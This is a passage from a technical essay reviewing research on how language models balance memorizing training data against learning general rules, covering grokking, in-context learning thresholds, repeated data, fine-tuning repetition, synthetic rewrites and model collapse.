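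A model can also retain facts without being able to recall the exact text. A fact usually appears in many different sentences, so skipping 2 percent of tokens rarely hides it completely. On the MMLU exam, the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model scored 61.6 percent, close to the 63.4 percent of a Llama 3.1 model of the same size. The larger Apertus model scored 65.2 percent, well below the 75.9 percent of its Llama counterpart, but the two differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the skipped tokens.

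A model that chooses by search also needs facts, because it has to predict the results of its options. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's parameter count from the number of obscure facts it knows, based on a capacity of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. This estimate would work equally well whether the model used those facts in a lookup policy or a search.

Basareh and colleagues provide some evidence that models save space when facts follow rules. In some of their datasets, each fact implied its reverse, as "A is married to B" implies "B is married to A". In others, two facts together implied a third. Models of a given size could learn more facts from these datasets than from random ones, so they must have used the rules instead of storing every fact separately. But these were the smallest models that could learn each dataset, so they had little room to store the facts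 any other way.

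## Does a model with room to memorize stop learning general rules?

Spare capacity doesn't by itself stop a network from learning general rules. In small experiments, some networks that could have stored every training answer learned the rule first, and others memorized the answers and learned the rule later. But extra capacity speeds up memorization, and in some settings it lets a network replace a general method with memorized cases after long training.

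### Grokking

A network groks when it fits all its training examples, fails on new ones, and then learns the underlying rule after many more epochs on the same data. Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed prime p. With p = 7, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 times 5 is 10, which wraps around to 3.

Song and Ye summarize the later explanations in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* Varma and colleagues described a circuit that memorizes quickly and a competing one that implements the rule. The second forms slowly but works with smaller parameters, so weight decay gradually favors it. Nanda and colleagues found that a network learning modular addition starts to build its general circuit before its accuracy on new examples improves.

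### Capacity and speed

Song and Ye tested whether grokking begins at the size where a model can first store its training answers. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on modular division, giving each model half of the possible divisions for one prime and testing it on the other half.

For p = 113, the training set has 6,328 divisions, and storing their answers takes about 43,000 bits. These models have a measured capacity of 0.8 bits per parameter, so about 55,000 parameters are enough. Some models slightly too small to store all the answers still learned the task almost perfectly, so they must have learned something shorter than the full list.

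Larger models had room for the list, yet many of them learned the rule without any delay. To explain this, Song and Ye measured two times for each model size. The generalization time is the number of epochs a model needs to reach 99 percent accuracy on new divisions. The memorization time is the number it needs to fit an equal amount of random answers, which have no rule. They fitted these times with

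memorization time = 2.94 × e^(15.5f)

generalization time = 8.02 × 10^8 / (p^0.45 × N^1.11)

Here f is the fraction of the model's capacity that the answers would fill. The table applies these formulas to p = 113.

| Parameters | Capacity the answers would fill | Epochs to memorize | Epochs to learn the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 46% | 3,700 | 220 |
| 200,000 | 28% | 210 | 120 |
| 400,000 | 14% | 25 | 57 |

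Both times fall as the model grows, but memorization time falls much faster. They are equal at about 240,000 parameters, more than four times the size needed to store the answers. Across the ten primes in the main experiments, this crossing point closely tracked the model size from which every training run memorized first, although that size was typically about a third smaller.

A model therefore memorizes first only if it has enough spare capacity to memorize faster than it learns the rule, which is more than the minimum it needs to memorize at all.

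More distinct examples can also keep a model from memorizing before it learns the rule. The number of possible divisions grows roughly with the square of p, and the formulas predict that beyond p = 168, or about 14,000 training examples, no model size would consistently memorize first. Song and Ye found no such size at p = 193, 197 or 199, although they found some at 173, 181 and 191.

These results come from one kind of arithmetic, which differs from language in two ways that matter. First, language models train on most of their text for only a few epochs. If a developer stopped the 400,000-parameter model after 30 epochs, it would have memorized its answers without learning the rule, so what looks like a delay in these experiments could be permanent in practice. Second, the rule for division always gives the right answer, so a model that has learned it gains nothing by also storing answers.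 But much of any text can't be predicted from general rules, so a language model can always lower its training loss by storing some of it.

### A stored list against a general method

Experiments on in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its parameters, include this second difference. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. The model saw up to 16 inputs, each paired with a noisy weighted sum of its numbers as the output, and had to predict every output from the pairs before it.

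The researchers drew a fixed number of tasks before training and reused them throughout, always with new inputs and noise. A model can do well on such data in two ways. It can store the training tasks, compare each one with the examples in the prompt, and average the tasks according to how well they fit:

w = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to e^(−eᵢ/2σ²)

Here wᵢ is stored task i, eᵢ is its total squared error on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Or the model can calculate the weights directly from the examples with ridge regression, a standard statistical method:

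w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X contains the inputs, y contains the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression works equally well on tasks the model has never seen. The stored list has a lower loss on the training tasks because it uses the fact that only those tasks occur.

The transformers trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved as if they were using the list and did badly on new tasks. As the number of training tasks rose, their predictions moved toward those of ridge regression. The main model, which had eight layers, had a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, training on more sequences per task moved the model's predictions closer to those based on the list, while above it, more sequences per task moved them closer to ridge regression, even though using the list would have given a lower training loss. For a smaller model with four layers, the threshold was between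 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training four times as long didn't change it.

The main model probably had room to store the list of 32,768 tasks at its threshold. By a common approximation it had about 1.6 million parameters, which could hold 5.7 million bits at the 3.6 bits per parameter estimated by Morris and colleagues. That allows over 20 bits for each weight in the list. Making this model wider didn't change its threshold, though making the smaller model wider or deeper raised that model's threshold. Computation could also be a limit, because using the list requires comparing thousands of tasks with the prompt in a fixed number of layers.

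Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, so models switched to the general method with fewer tasks, but it also made their predictions less accurate. The threshold rose about in proportion to the number of weights per task, from roughly 16,000 tasks with eight weights to 65,000 with 32. A list covering all possible tasks with 32 weights would need vastly more than 65,000 entries.

### Trading loss against complexity

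Wurgaft and colleagues explain this threshold as a tradeoff between how well a solution predicts the training data and how long it takes to describe. They studied linear regression, a classification task, and a task in which the model estimates the mix of colored balls in an urn. With t training steps and k distinct tasks, they write the log odds that the model uses the stored list as

γ × t^(1−a) × ΔL(k) − ln 2 × (K_list(k)^b − K_rule^b)

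ΔL is how much lower the list's training loss is than the general method's. K_list and K_rule are the description lengths of the two solutions, which the researchers estimated by compressing code and data for each. They fitted a, b and γ to the trained models' behavior. The formula's odds correlated at 0.98 or more with the models' actual position between the two solutions.

As in the earlier example with 100,000 cases, training favors the shorter method until the list's accumulated advantage in loss outweighs its length. Adding tasks lengthens the list and usually reduces its advantage, which delays the switch. The delay can be large because evidence grows less than proportionally with training steps. If a were 0.5, doubling the complexity penalty would quadruple the time before the model switched to the list.

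Raventós and colleagues found that models trained on more tasks than the threshold only moved closer to the general method. Wurgaft and colleagues instead saw a slow drift toward the list even with many tasks, so they think the threshold partly depends on how long the models were trained. They agree that models could keep using the general method indefinitely if there are so many tasks that both solutions make almost the same predictions.

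This difference could matter a lot for a language model trained on repeated text. If there is a true threshold, a sufficiently varied training set keeps the model using general methods however often the developer repeats it, but if Wurgaft and colleagues are right, variety mainly delays the model's shift to memorization.

### Two thresholds

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, studied how a one-layer transformer moves from memorizing to generalizing during training. Each prompt contained 100 labeled items, then repeated one of them without its label. The model could supply the missing label by copying it from the matching item in the prompt or by memorizing the label of every item in the training set. It memorized when the training set had far fewer than about 10,000 items and copied when it had far more.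 Near 10,000, models that differed only in their random starting parameters ended up doing one or the other, rarely a mixture.

Their analysis treats copying and memorizing as separate circuits that share an error signal. Early in training, the copying circuit grows at a rate proportional to c/n, where n is the number of items in the prompt and c is the average probability that the memorizing circuit gives to the wrong label. As the model memorizes, c falls, leaving less error for the copying circuit to learn from. If c reaches zero before copying has formed, copying never forms. More items slow memorization, which gives copying time to develop. In this network, the threshold depended on how fast the model memorized and not on its capacity, but the analysis implies that capacity could set the threshold in other architectures.

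Both limits appear in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026). The researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A model can predict the next state by counting which states followed the current one earlier in the sequence. It can also identify which training chain produced the sequence and recall that chain's probabilities, which works with a shorter sequence but requires storing every chain.

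With few chains, the models memorized and never learned to count. Above a first threshold, set by the relative speed of the two circuits, they learned to count but later switched to recalling stored chains. The counting phase lasted longer as the number of chains approached a second, higher threshold, and its length was roughly inversely proportional to the square of the remaining distance. Beyond that threshold, the models appeared to keep counting indefinitely. Gibson and colleagues suggest that the second threshold comes from limited capacity, because models above it couldn't reliably store any of the chains.

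Spare capacity therefore determines whether a general method lasts, while its appearance in the first place depends on speed. A larger model should have a higher second threshold, so a set of tasks varied enough to keep a small model general might not be varied enough for a large one. This is probably the best evidence that overparameterization weakens general solutions, although Gibson and colleagues observed it only in a very small network.

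Other work finds that general methods can be temporary. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a similar sequence for documents generated from a fixed set of topics. Above a threshold of diversity, the model learns a general solution first and later replaces it with a specialized one. The general solution lasts longer when there are more topics. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), the final solution combined information from the prompt with stored answers, and the two strategies helped each other form during training. A model that loses a general method therefore doesn't necessarily rely on stored answers alone.

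Grokking happens in the opposite order, with the model storing answers first and learning a rule later. This is probably because the division rule predicts the training data perfectly, so weight decay can push the model toward the rule's smaller parameters without increasing the loss. In the Markov chain and regression experiments, the stored list predicts the training data better than the general method does, so long training pushes the model toward the list.

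### Why distinct tasks matter more than examples

In their main experiments, Raventós and colleagues varied the number of tasks but trained every model on 128 million sequences, none of them repeated. The model trained on 64 tasks saw 2 million sequences from each and used the list of training tasks, while the model trained on 32,768 tasks saw about 3,900 from each and used ridge regression. Even 128 million different examples did not produce a general method when they came from only 64 tasks.

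The reason is the same as in the break-even calculation: only a new task adds an entry to the list.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) qualifies this explanation by noting that adding tasks to a training run of fixed length also leaves less data for each one. In experiments that held each less common task's share of the data constant, the model kept retrieving stored tasks at every number of tasks tested. The paper concludes that having less data per task causes the switch away from retrieval, and that wider models need more tasks before they switch. This fits Raventós and colleagues' results below their threshold but not above it, where doubling the data per task moved the model further from retrieving stored tasks.

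Repeating text shows a model the same cases more often without adding new ones, so below the threshold both explanations predict that the model will rely more on stored cases. Repeated text also gives the model more to memorize than these experiments did, because the wording is the same every time and the model can store whole passages as well as the tasks behind them.

It's hard to say where real text falls relative to these thresholds because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, nobody has a clear way to divide a large text collection into tasks and count them. A web-scale collection probably contains some tasks with millions of distinct cases, such as continuing an ordinary sentence, and others with a few hundred. A language model could use general methods for the first group and stored cases for the second, and more epochs might change which it uses for some tasks.

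### Damage to copying

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic looked for this kind of damage inside language models. They trained models with up to about a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. In the main series, 90 percent of the tokens were unique and 10 percent repeated a small set of text. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when 100 million tokens were repeated 100 times, which raised its held-out loss nearly to that of a model less than half its size.

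They then tested copying, a skill that doesn't depend on what the text says, by measuring the models' loss on a passage made of the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel repeated 11 times. When 3 percent of the training tokens were repeats, and the number of repetitions was the most harmful one, models copied only as well as models a third of their size, but their general held-out loss was no worse than that of models about 15 percent smaller.

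Transformers copy partly with induction heads. One attention head records which token came before each token in the prompt. A second finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Hernandez and colleagues measured how strongly attention heads attended to the correct earlier token. On this measure, the same 3 percent of repeated data reduced models' effective size by about a third on average.

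The effect on individual words was visible in small models with a single layer, which copy by a simpler mechanism. The last three times "Potters" appeared in the paragraph, the model trained on unique text gave the correct ending more than 97 percent probability after "Pot", while the model trained with 10 percent repeats gave it less than 4 percent.

A rough calculation in the paper shows why training can produce this result. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0, and a model half that size has a loss of about 2.2. If the larger model memorized the repeated tenth of its data perfectly but predicted everything else only as well as the smaller one, its average training loss would be 0.9 × 2.2 = 1.98, slightly below 2.0. Memorization can therefore lower the average loss even if it takes up as much capacity as half the model.

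They suspected that the damage peaks when the model can memorize the repeated text, but only by using a large fraction of its capacity. The 100 million repeated tokens that did the most damage would fill about 10 percent of the model's capacity if it stores 3.6 bits per parameter, or more than a third if it stores only 1 bit. Chudnovsky and colleagues later found the worst damage at around 1 percent of capacity, so lack of room can't be the whole explanation.

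More capacity reduced the damage from repetition in some cases. With 1,220 repeats, models with 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models about half their size, while a model with 1 billion parameters performed like one 80 percent of its size. This goes against the simplest form of the worry that room to memorize stops a model from learning general rules. Memorization may do the most harm when it competes with general circuits for parameters, and a larger model can have room for both.

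The 800-million-parameter model also had more than 100 unique tokens per parameter, well above the compute-optimal ratio of 20. Repetition damaged a general mechanism even though the model was not overparameterized by either measure.

### Repetition can also help a model learn a rule

In later experiments, repetition sometimes sped up the formation of induction heads. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find a token in a list of pairs and return its partner. The models learned up to four times faster when the queried token appeared several times in the same prompt, and up to twice as fast when the same few tokens were queried more often across different prompts.

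The researchers explain the speedup with a simplified model that has to find the one relevant token among many. At first its attention is spread evenly, so it gets only a weak signal about what to do with the relevant token. If one token appears there often, the model quickly learns how to handle that token, and this strengthens the signal about where to look. The length of the initial period without progress is proportional to

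T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

T is the length of the prompt, d is the number of dimensions describing each token, and p is the probability of the repeated token. With d = 64, using the same token in half the examples would cut this period to about a quarter of its length.

Too much repetition led models to learn narrow solutions. For example, if the queried token usually appeared several times in a prompt, a model could often answer correctly by choosing the most frequent value without matching anything. Varied data also worked better in the long run.

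Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, found an even larger benefit on arithmetic. They trained transformers with 35 million parameters to multiply two numbers of up to a million and give the remainder after dividing the product by 67. Every model in the table processed 600 million examples. The last column compares the information in the answers with the model's capacity, assuming 3.6 bits per parameter.

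| Distinct examples | Average uses of each | Models reaching 99% accuracy | Answers relative to capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60 | 0 of 5 | 48% |
| 25 million | 24 | 6 of 25 | 120% |
| 50 million | 12 | 7 of 25 | 240% |
| 100 million | 6 | 0 of 30 | 480% |
| 600 million | 1 | 0 of 30 | 2,900% |

The models didn't learn the rule from examples they saw only once, but some learned it from a smaller set seen 12 or 24 times. With 10 million examples or fewer, they overfitted. The switch from overfitting to learning the rule happens near the number of examples whose answers would just fill the model's capacity, as expected if models learn a rule when they can't store the cases. This match could be a coincidence, because capacity estimates for other tasks are several times lower.

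Repeating only part of the data also worked. When 25 million examples appeared 18 times each, alongside 150 million that appeared once, accuracy reached 92 percent. The repeated examples were chosen at random, and choosing them more carefully didn't help.

These models were trained from scratch, so repetition can help even models without much prior knowledge. But the examples came from a simple exact rule, and even the most successful training sets had tens of millions of distinct cases. Repetition helped when it was moderate and spread over many cases, but not when fewer cases were repeated heavily.

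### Memorizing examples of reasoning

Developers usually finish training a language model on a much smaller set of worked examples, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) tested repetition at this stage, using long solutions written by other models as the examples. They trained each model for 51,200 updates, with one example per update, and varied how many of the examples were distinct. The accuracy figures are averages over two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and 2025) and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

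| Distinct examples | Epochs | Training tokens predicted correctly, Olmo3-7B | Accuracy, Olmo3-7B | Accuracy, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 75.7% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| 12,800 | 4 | 84.1% | 27.6% | 21.8% |
| 3,200 | 16 | 98.0% | 38.5% | 25.7% |
| 1,600 | 32 | 100% | 38.8% | 22.9% |
| 400 | 128 | 100% | 38.4% | 12.4% |

The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model's accuracy more than doubled between one epoch and near-complete memorization. Its loss on held-out solutions rose at the same time, so by the usual definition it was overfitting. The smaller Qwen model's accuracy peaked at 29.1 percent after eight epochs and then fell, but it was still higher after 128 epochs than after one.

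Most of the gain seems to come from learning to finish answers within the 30,000-token limit. Olmo finished 31 percent of its answers to the GPQA questions after one epoch and 99 percent after 16. Of the finished answers, 43 percent were correct after one epoch and 41 percent after 16. The questions it finished after one epoch may have been easier, so its reasoning could have improved somewhat without raising this percentage, but these results give little reason to think that the model learned new general procedures through memorization.

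Whether the solutions were correct also seemed to matter little. After 16 epochs on solutions with wrong final answers, Olmo scored 40.0 percent on the 2024 competition problems, compared with 37.3 percent after training on correct ones. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition brings out abilities the model already has, but they leave the cause as an open problem.

Memorization may have done so little harm during fine-tuning because the model already had general circuits before the repetition began. In Nguyen and Reddy's analysis, memorization prevents a general circuit from forming by removing the error that would train it. That can't happen to a circuit that already exists. Long training could still erode an existing circuit, but 51,200 single-example updates are few compared with pretraining.

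The examples also took up very little of the model's capacity. Kopiczko and colleagues removed solutions longer than 10,000 tokens, so 3,200 solutions contain at most 32 million tokens. If each token carries 2 nats of unpredictable information, storing them all would use less than half a percent of the capacity of a 7-billion-parameter model. Each solution also contains many reasoning steps, so there are many more distinct cases than examples.

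The timing of repetition may matter as much as the amount. Hernandez and colleagues found that models pretrained on heavily repeated text did worse after fine-tuning on computer code than models pretrained on unique text, though the difference shrank with further training. In one case, a model pretrained on repeated text did worse than a model trained on the code from scratch. Some developers repeat curated text near the end of pretraining, which might have effects closer to those of fine-tuning, but these experiments didn't test this.

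### Whether repetition replaces search with heuristics

No published experiment appears to vary repetition and then check whether a model searches or relies on heuristics. The studies above compare stored cases with general methods that don't search. Ridge regression calculates its answer directly, and an induction head copies from the prompt. Using the stored list in the regression experiments is closer to search, because the model scores many candidate tasks by how well they fit the prompt. A model that replaces a general method with memorization could therefore compare more options than before.

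The closest evidence comes from *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), which trained transformers from scratch on a planning task, finding paths through branching graphs. The models first learned which points were connected, but could still only guess which branch to take. Some then abruptly learned to plan several steps ahead. In the others, the training loss kept falling while the loss on new graphs rose, so they were memorizing the training graphs. These models memorized after failing to learn to plan, but the experiments didn't test whether fewer repeats or more distinct graphs would have made planning easier to learn.

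It seems feasible to test this directly by training the same network on different numbers of distinct puzzles for a fixed number of steps, so that fewer puzzles means more repetition. *Internalized Experience* (2026) uses this kind of design to study whether models learn the rules of planning tasks. For the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues have shown how to find an internal plan and check that it affects the network's moves. Repeating their analysis at each level of repetition and for several network sizes would show whether planning disappears as repetition increases and whether spare capacity makes it disappear sooner.

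## Does synthetic data count as new data?

In the regression and Markov chain experiments, a transformer kept using a general method only if its training data contained enough distinct tasks. Repeating text adds no new tasks. Developers who run short of text can also generate more, but generated datasets vary in whether they add new wording, facts or problems.

| Kind of data | New wording | New facts | New problems |
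|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic rewrites of existing documents | Yes | Only what the rewriter adds | Few |
| Text written from a model's own knowledge | Yes | Some, if the generator knows things the training text lacks, though they may be false | Some |
| Procedurally generated data, such as random bracket sequences | Yes | None about the world | Unlimited, but of few kinds |
| Attempts at tasks in reinforcement learning | Yes | Whether each attempt succeeded | As many as the developer can collect or generate |

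### What a rewrite adds

A rewrite depends on the source document, the rewriting model and that model's random choices. The random choices contain no information about the world, so a model trained on rewrites can't learn anything about the world that wasn't already in the source or in the rewriting model's parameters.

Rewrites can still change what a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, created biographies of 100,000 invented people, so the information in each biography can be measured in bits. Each one gives a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work, which together contain about 50 bits, 16 of them in the birth date. Each of the six sentences follows one of about 50 templates, so the choice of wording adds another 34 bits, and shuffling the sentences adds about 9 more.

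Suppose the training text contains five biographies of each person, all worded and ordered differently. Storing a person's 50 bits of facts lowers the loss by 50 bits on every biography, or 250 bits per pass. Storing the five wordings takes about 217 bits and lowers the loss by the same amount per pass. Each bit of capacity used for facts therefore lowers the loss five times as much as a bit used for wording. With one biography per person, the two lower it equally.

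### Varied biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model with 124 million parameters on the biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half. They varied the biographies but kept the model and training settings the same.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
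| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, always in the same order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

The model trained on one biography per person had memorized the text almost perfectly, but it usually couldn't use the facts to answer a question. Most of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name. A larger model, with 682 million parameters, also failed after 1,350 passes.

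To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only at the word just before it appeared. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from all the preceding text, including the birth date and university. When the model had trained on five shuffled wordings of each biography, classifiers could read all six facts almost as soon as the name appeared, so the model had linked them to the person.

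At 3.6 bits per parameter, the smaller model could have stored all five biographies of every person word for word in about a tenth of its capacity, but it still learned the shared facts. This suggests that training favors shared content even when nothing forces the model to compress. The experiment also largely separates the effect of variety from that of repetition, which the earlier experiment with fictional events couldn't do.

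Giving some people several biographies also improved the model's answers about people who had only one. Separately, mixing questions about half of the people into the original training raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6 percent, even when each person had only one biography.

But a list of facts about people is still a lookup table. Rewording adds passages to store but no new facts, so it favors storing facts over storing text. It does not make replacing the table of facts with a general procedure any more advantageous.

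### How much text to rewrite

Rewriting uses computing power that could go into training. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, allow for this cost. Their law predicts the loss from w, the share of training tokens that are rewrites:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(w) + F

The first two terms come from the Chinchilla law. F is an overfitting penalty adapted from the additive law of Lovelace and colleagues:

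F = P(1 − w)^s × (passes over the natural text − 1)

F is zero if the model goes over the natural text no more than once. E(w) is the loss that an ideal model would reach after unlimited training on the mixture:

E(w) = E₀ − λₙ ln(1 − (1 − ρₙ)w) − λₛ ln(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)w)

Here λₙ is the share of the test text that resembles natural training text more than it resembles rewrites, and ρₙ is how well rewrites cover that share compared with natural text. λₛ and ρₛ are defined the same way, with natural text and rewrites swapped. The first logarithm measures the harm from removing natural text, and the second measures the benefit of adding rewrites.

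Roberts and colleagues measure loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode one byte of text. Their fitted constants give these changes in the ideal model's loss:

| Share of rewrites | Change from natural text alone |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.076 |
| 32% | −0.082 |
| 100% | −0.015 |

More than 90 percent of the possible benefit comes from the first 10 percent of rewrites. The exact figure is uncertain because the fitted ρₛ is the lowest value the researchers allowed, but the result suggests that rewrites mainly supply kinds of text that are rare in the natural collection.

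Training takes 6ND operations, and rewriting adds 4NᵣwD, where Nᵣ is the number of parameters in the rewriter. Roberts and colleagues used rewrites by SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. With a budget of 10^19 operations, the best model to train has about 550 million parameters, and generating a rewritten token takes twice as much computation as training on it. With 10^22 operations, the best model has 22 billion parameters, and generating a rewritten token takes 5 percent as much computation as training on it.

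The best share of rewrites therefore rises with the compute budget, from under 10 percent at 3 × 10^18 operations to 32 percent at 10^22. The law assumes that the best share would be about 33 percent at every scale if rewriting took no compute, so this rise doesn't show that larger models benefit more from rewrites.

To test the prediction, the researchers trained four 22-billion-parameter models on 74 billion tokens each, with rewrites making up 0, 32, 50 or 100 percent of the text. The model trained on 32 percent rewrites had the lowest loss, 0.983 bits per byte, which was within 1.1 percent of the forecast. The model trained only on natural text had a loss of 1.061. At four bytes per token, the difference is about 0.2 nats per token, the unit used in the Chinchilla law.

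About a third of this improvement came from one of the 16 test collections, which consists of computer code. SmolLM2 had trained on much more code than the natural text contained, so its rewrites probably passed on some of what it had learned. On the ordinary web pages of C4, the loss was practically unchanged. But the new model predicted 10 of the 16 collections better than SmolLM2 did, with about a tenth of the training compute, so a model trained on rewrites can outperform the model that wrote them.

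The derivation of E(w) also implies that rewrites can help an ideal model only with text that the natural training text represents poorly, so they can't help if the test text comes from the same distribution as the natural training text.

### Rewriting a fixed supply

Roberts and colleagues also tested a real shortage, with only 5 billion natural tokens available. They trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters. Each had its own rewriter, a model of the same size that had trained on the same text for one pass. The rewriters also learned from 7 million tokens of sample rewrites by a stronger model, GLM-5.2, because a model that has only learned to predict text usually can't follow instructions. The rewriters turned documents into mathematical explanations, lists of questions and answers, tables, and tutorials.

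These are the results for the largest model, with enough compute for 24 passes over the natural text:

| Training text | Loss in bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Natural text, after all 24 passes | 1.51 |
| Natural text, at the best point in the same run | 1.24 |
| Rewrites only | 1.26 |
| 71% rewrites, 29% natural text | 1.16 |

Training on rewrites alone was slightly worse than training on natural text and stopping early, but mixing the two was clearly better than either. At every model size, the best mixture beat the best run on natural text alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13 percent when there was enough compute for three passes to 71 percent when there was enough for 24.

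The 71 percent mixture contained about 58 billion rewritten tokens, each used once, and fewer than five passes over the natural text. The model had 1.7 distinct tokens per parameter if only natural text counts, which is close to the estimated storage threshold of 1.4, but 21 if the rewrites also count as new text.

The better figure for exact wording is 21, because a model needs room for every version to reproduce them all. For facts, 1.7 is much closer, since almost everything in the rewrites came from the same 5 billion tokens. A model can therefore have too little room to store its training text word for word but enough to store nearly every fact in it.

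The experiment may overstate the advantage of rewrites over repetition. Roberts and colleagues based their training settings on a small model trained on 2.5 billion tokens, but Kim and colleagues found that heavily repeated text needs about 30 times the usual weight decay. Tuning the settings separately for each number of passes would probably have reduced the overfitting on natural text. The benefit of rewrites also depended on the task. For the largest model, they always helped with mathematics and code, but natural text alone was better for general question answering until the budget exceeded six passes.

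### Mixing rewrites with web text

*Rephrasing the Web* (2024) was an early test of training on rewritten web pages. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 150 billion tokens of web text and rewrites, predicted a varied set of test texts better than the same model trained for twice as long on web text alone.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared mixtures more systematically by training over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote three kinds of text: web pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters based only on keywords.

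When training text was plentiful, models trained on one third rewrites and two thirds web pages needed five to ten times less training to reach the same loss as models trained on web pages alone. Training on rewrites alone was no faster than training on web pages, and the fitted trend predicts that it would give worse results in larger models. Training on textbooks alone was clearly worse. A mixture with one third textbooks beat web pages after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds textbooks didn't.

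In a finer search, Kang and colleagues found that the best share for rewrites was about 30 percent. They can't be more precise because they tested 20 percent and 50 percent but nothing in between. Roberts and colleagues found a similar share, 32 percent, although they counted the resources used for rewriting and Kang and colleagues didn't. Both studies replaced fresh natural text with rewrites, so their figures don't apply directly to a developer who would otherwise have to repeat text. In the test with 5 billion natural tokens, the best share was much higher.

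*Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) compares rewriting web text with training on the same text a second time. DatologyAI sells data curation, and the paper presents BeyondWeb, the company's own system for rewriting web text. Each model in the table had 1 billion parameters and processed 20 billion tokens. The scores are averages over 14 tests.

| Training text | Average score |
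|---|---|
| 10 billion natural tokens, twice | 45.5% |
| 20 billion unique natural tokens | 46.2% |
| 10 billion natural tokens, plus continuations by a model | 46.2% |
| 10 billion natural tokens, plus rewrites of the same text | 49.2% |
| Natural text plus BeyondWeb | 50.4% |

Doubling the amount of unique text raised the score by only 0.7 points, so a shortage of unique text wasn't limiting these models much. Rewriting the same text raised the score by 3.7 points, so the benefit must come from something other than less repetition, perhaps a format closer to the test questions or a higher density of useful information. Training on plain summaries gave about the same score as training on textbook-style text that a much larger model had written from its own knowledge.

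New facts seemed to matter less than source quality. Rewriting a different, lower-quality set of web pages gave a score of 48.6 percent, slightly lower than rewriting the high-quality pages already in the training set.

*RePro* (2025) makes a fairer comparison by counting the compute spent on rewriting. In its baseline, a model in the billion-parameter range trained for four passes over the best 28.8 billion of 72 billion natural tokens, or 115.2 billion tokens in total. Splitting the same total compute between rewriting and training worked better.

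These studies also tested whether larger rewriters produce better training text. Kang and colleagues found that rewrites by an 8-billion-parameter model worked better than those by a 3-billion-parameter model, but a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further improvement. DatologyAI saw little benefit beyond 3 billion parameters. If the main benefit were knowledge passed on from the rewriter, the largest rewriters should have worked best.

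### Do rewrites help larger models?

Qin and colleagues also fitted their law to paraphrases, by the same SmolLM2 model. For paraphrases, R*, the ceiling on what derived text is worth, falls steeply with model size:

R* = e^30.5 × (U/N)^−1.52 × N^−1.30

At 20 unique tokens per parameter, R* for paraphrases is about 36 for a model with 30 million parameters, 0.7 for one with 600 million and 0.03 for one with 7 billion. Unlimited paraphrases would therefore help the 7-billion-parameter model only as much as 3 percent more fresh text. R* for repetition falls much more slowly as models grow, so repeating text is the better choice above about 94 million parameters.

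Roberts and colleagues object that rewrites clearly helped their 22-billion-parameter model. Qin and colleagues extrapolated from models with at most 600 million parameters, so their forecast for 7 billion parameters was uncertain. But the two results may be compatible. Qin and colleagues measured loss on held-out text from the same collection as the training text, and the theory behind E(w) predicts no benefit for an ideal model in that case. Roberts and colleagues used 16 collections, several of which differ a lot from educational web pages.

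Rewrites therefore seem to help small models get more from scarce text and to help models of any size with text that the original collection underrepresents. Only the first benefit substitutes for new text of the same kind.

### Model collapse

A common objection is that models trained on the output of other models will get steadily worse, a process called model collapse. A model produces rare words and ideas less often than people do, and it introduces errors. If each model learns only from the output of the one before it, rare content disappears and the errors accumulate.

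A simple calculation shows why it matters whether generated data replaces real data or adds to it. Suppose n real samples give an estimate of some average, with an expected squared error of σ²/n. Each later generation draws n samples from a model based on the previous estimate. If only these new samples go into the next estimate, the expected squared error after g generations is

g × σ²/n

If the developer keeps all the earlier samples as well, it is

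(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/g²) × σ²/n

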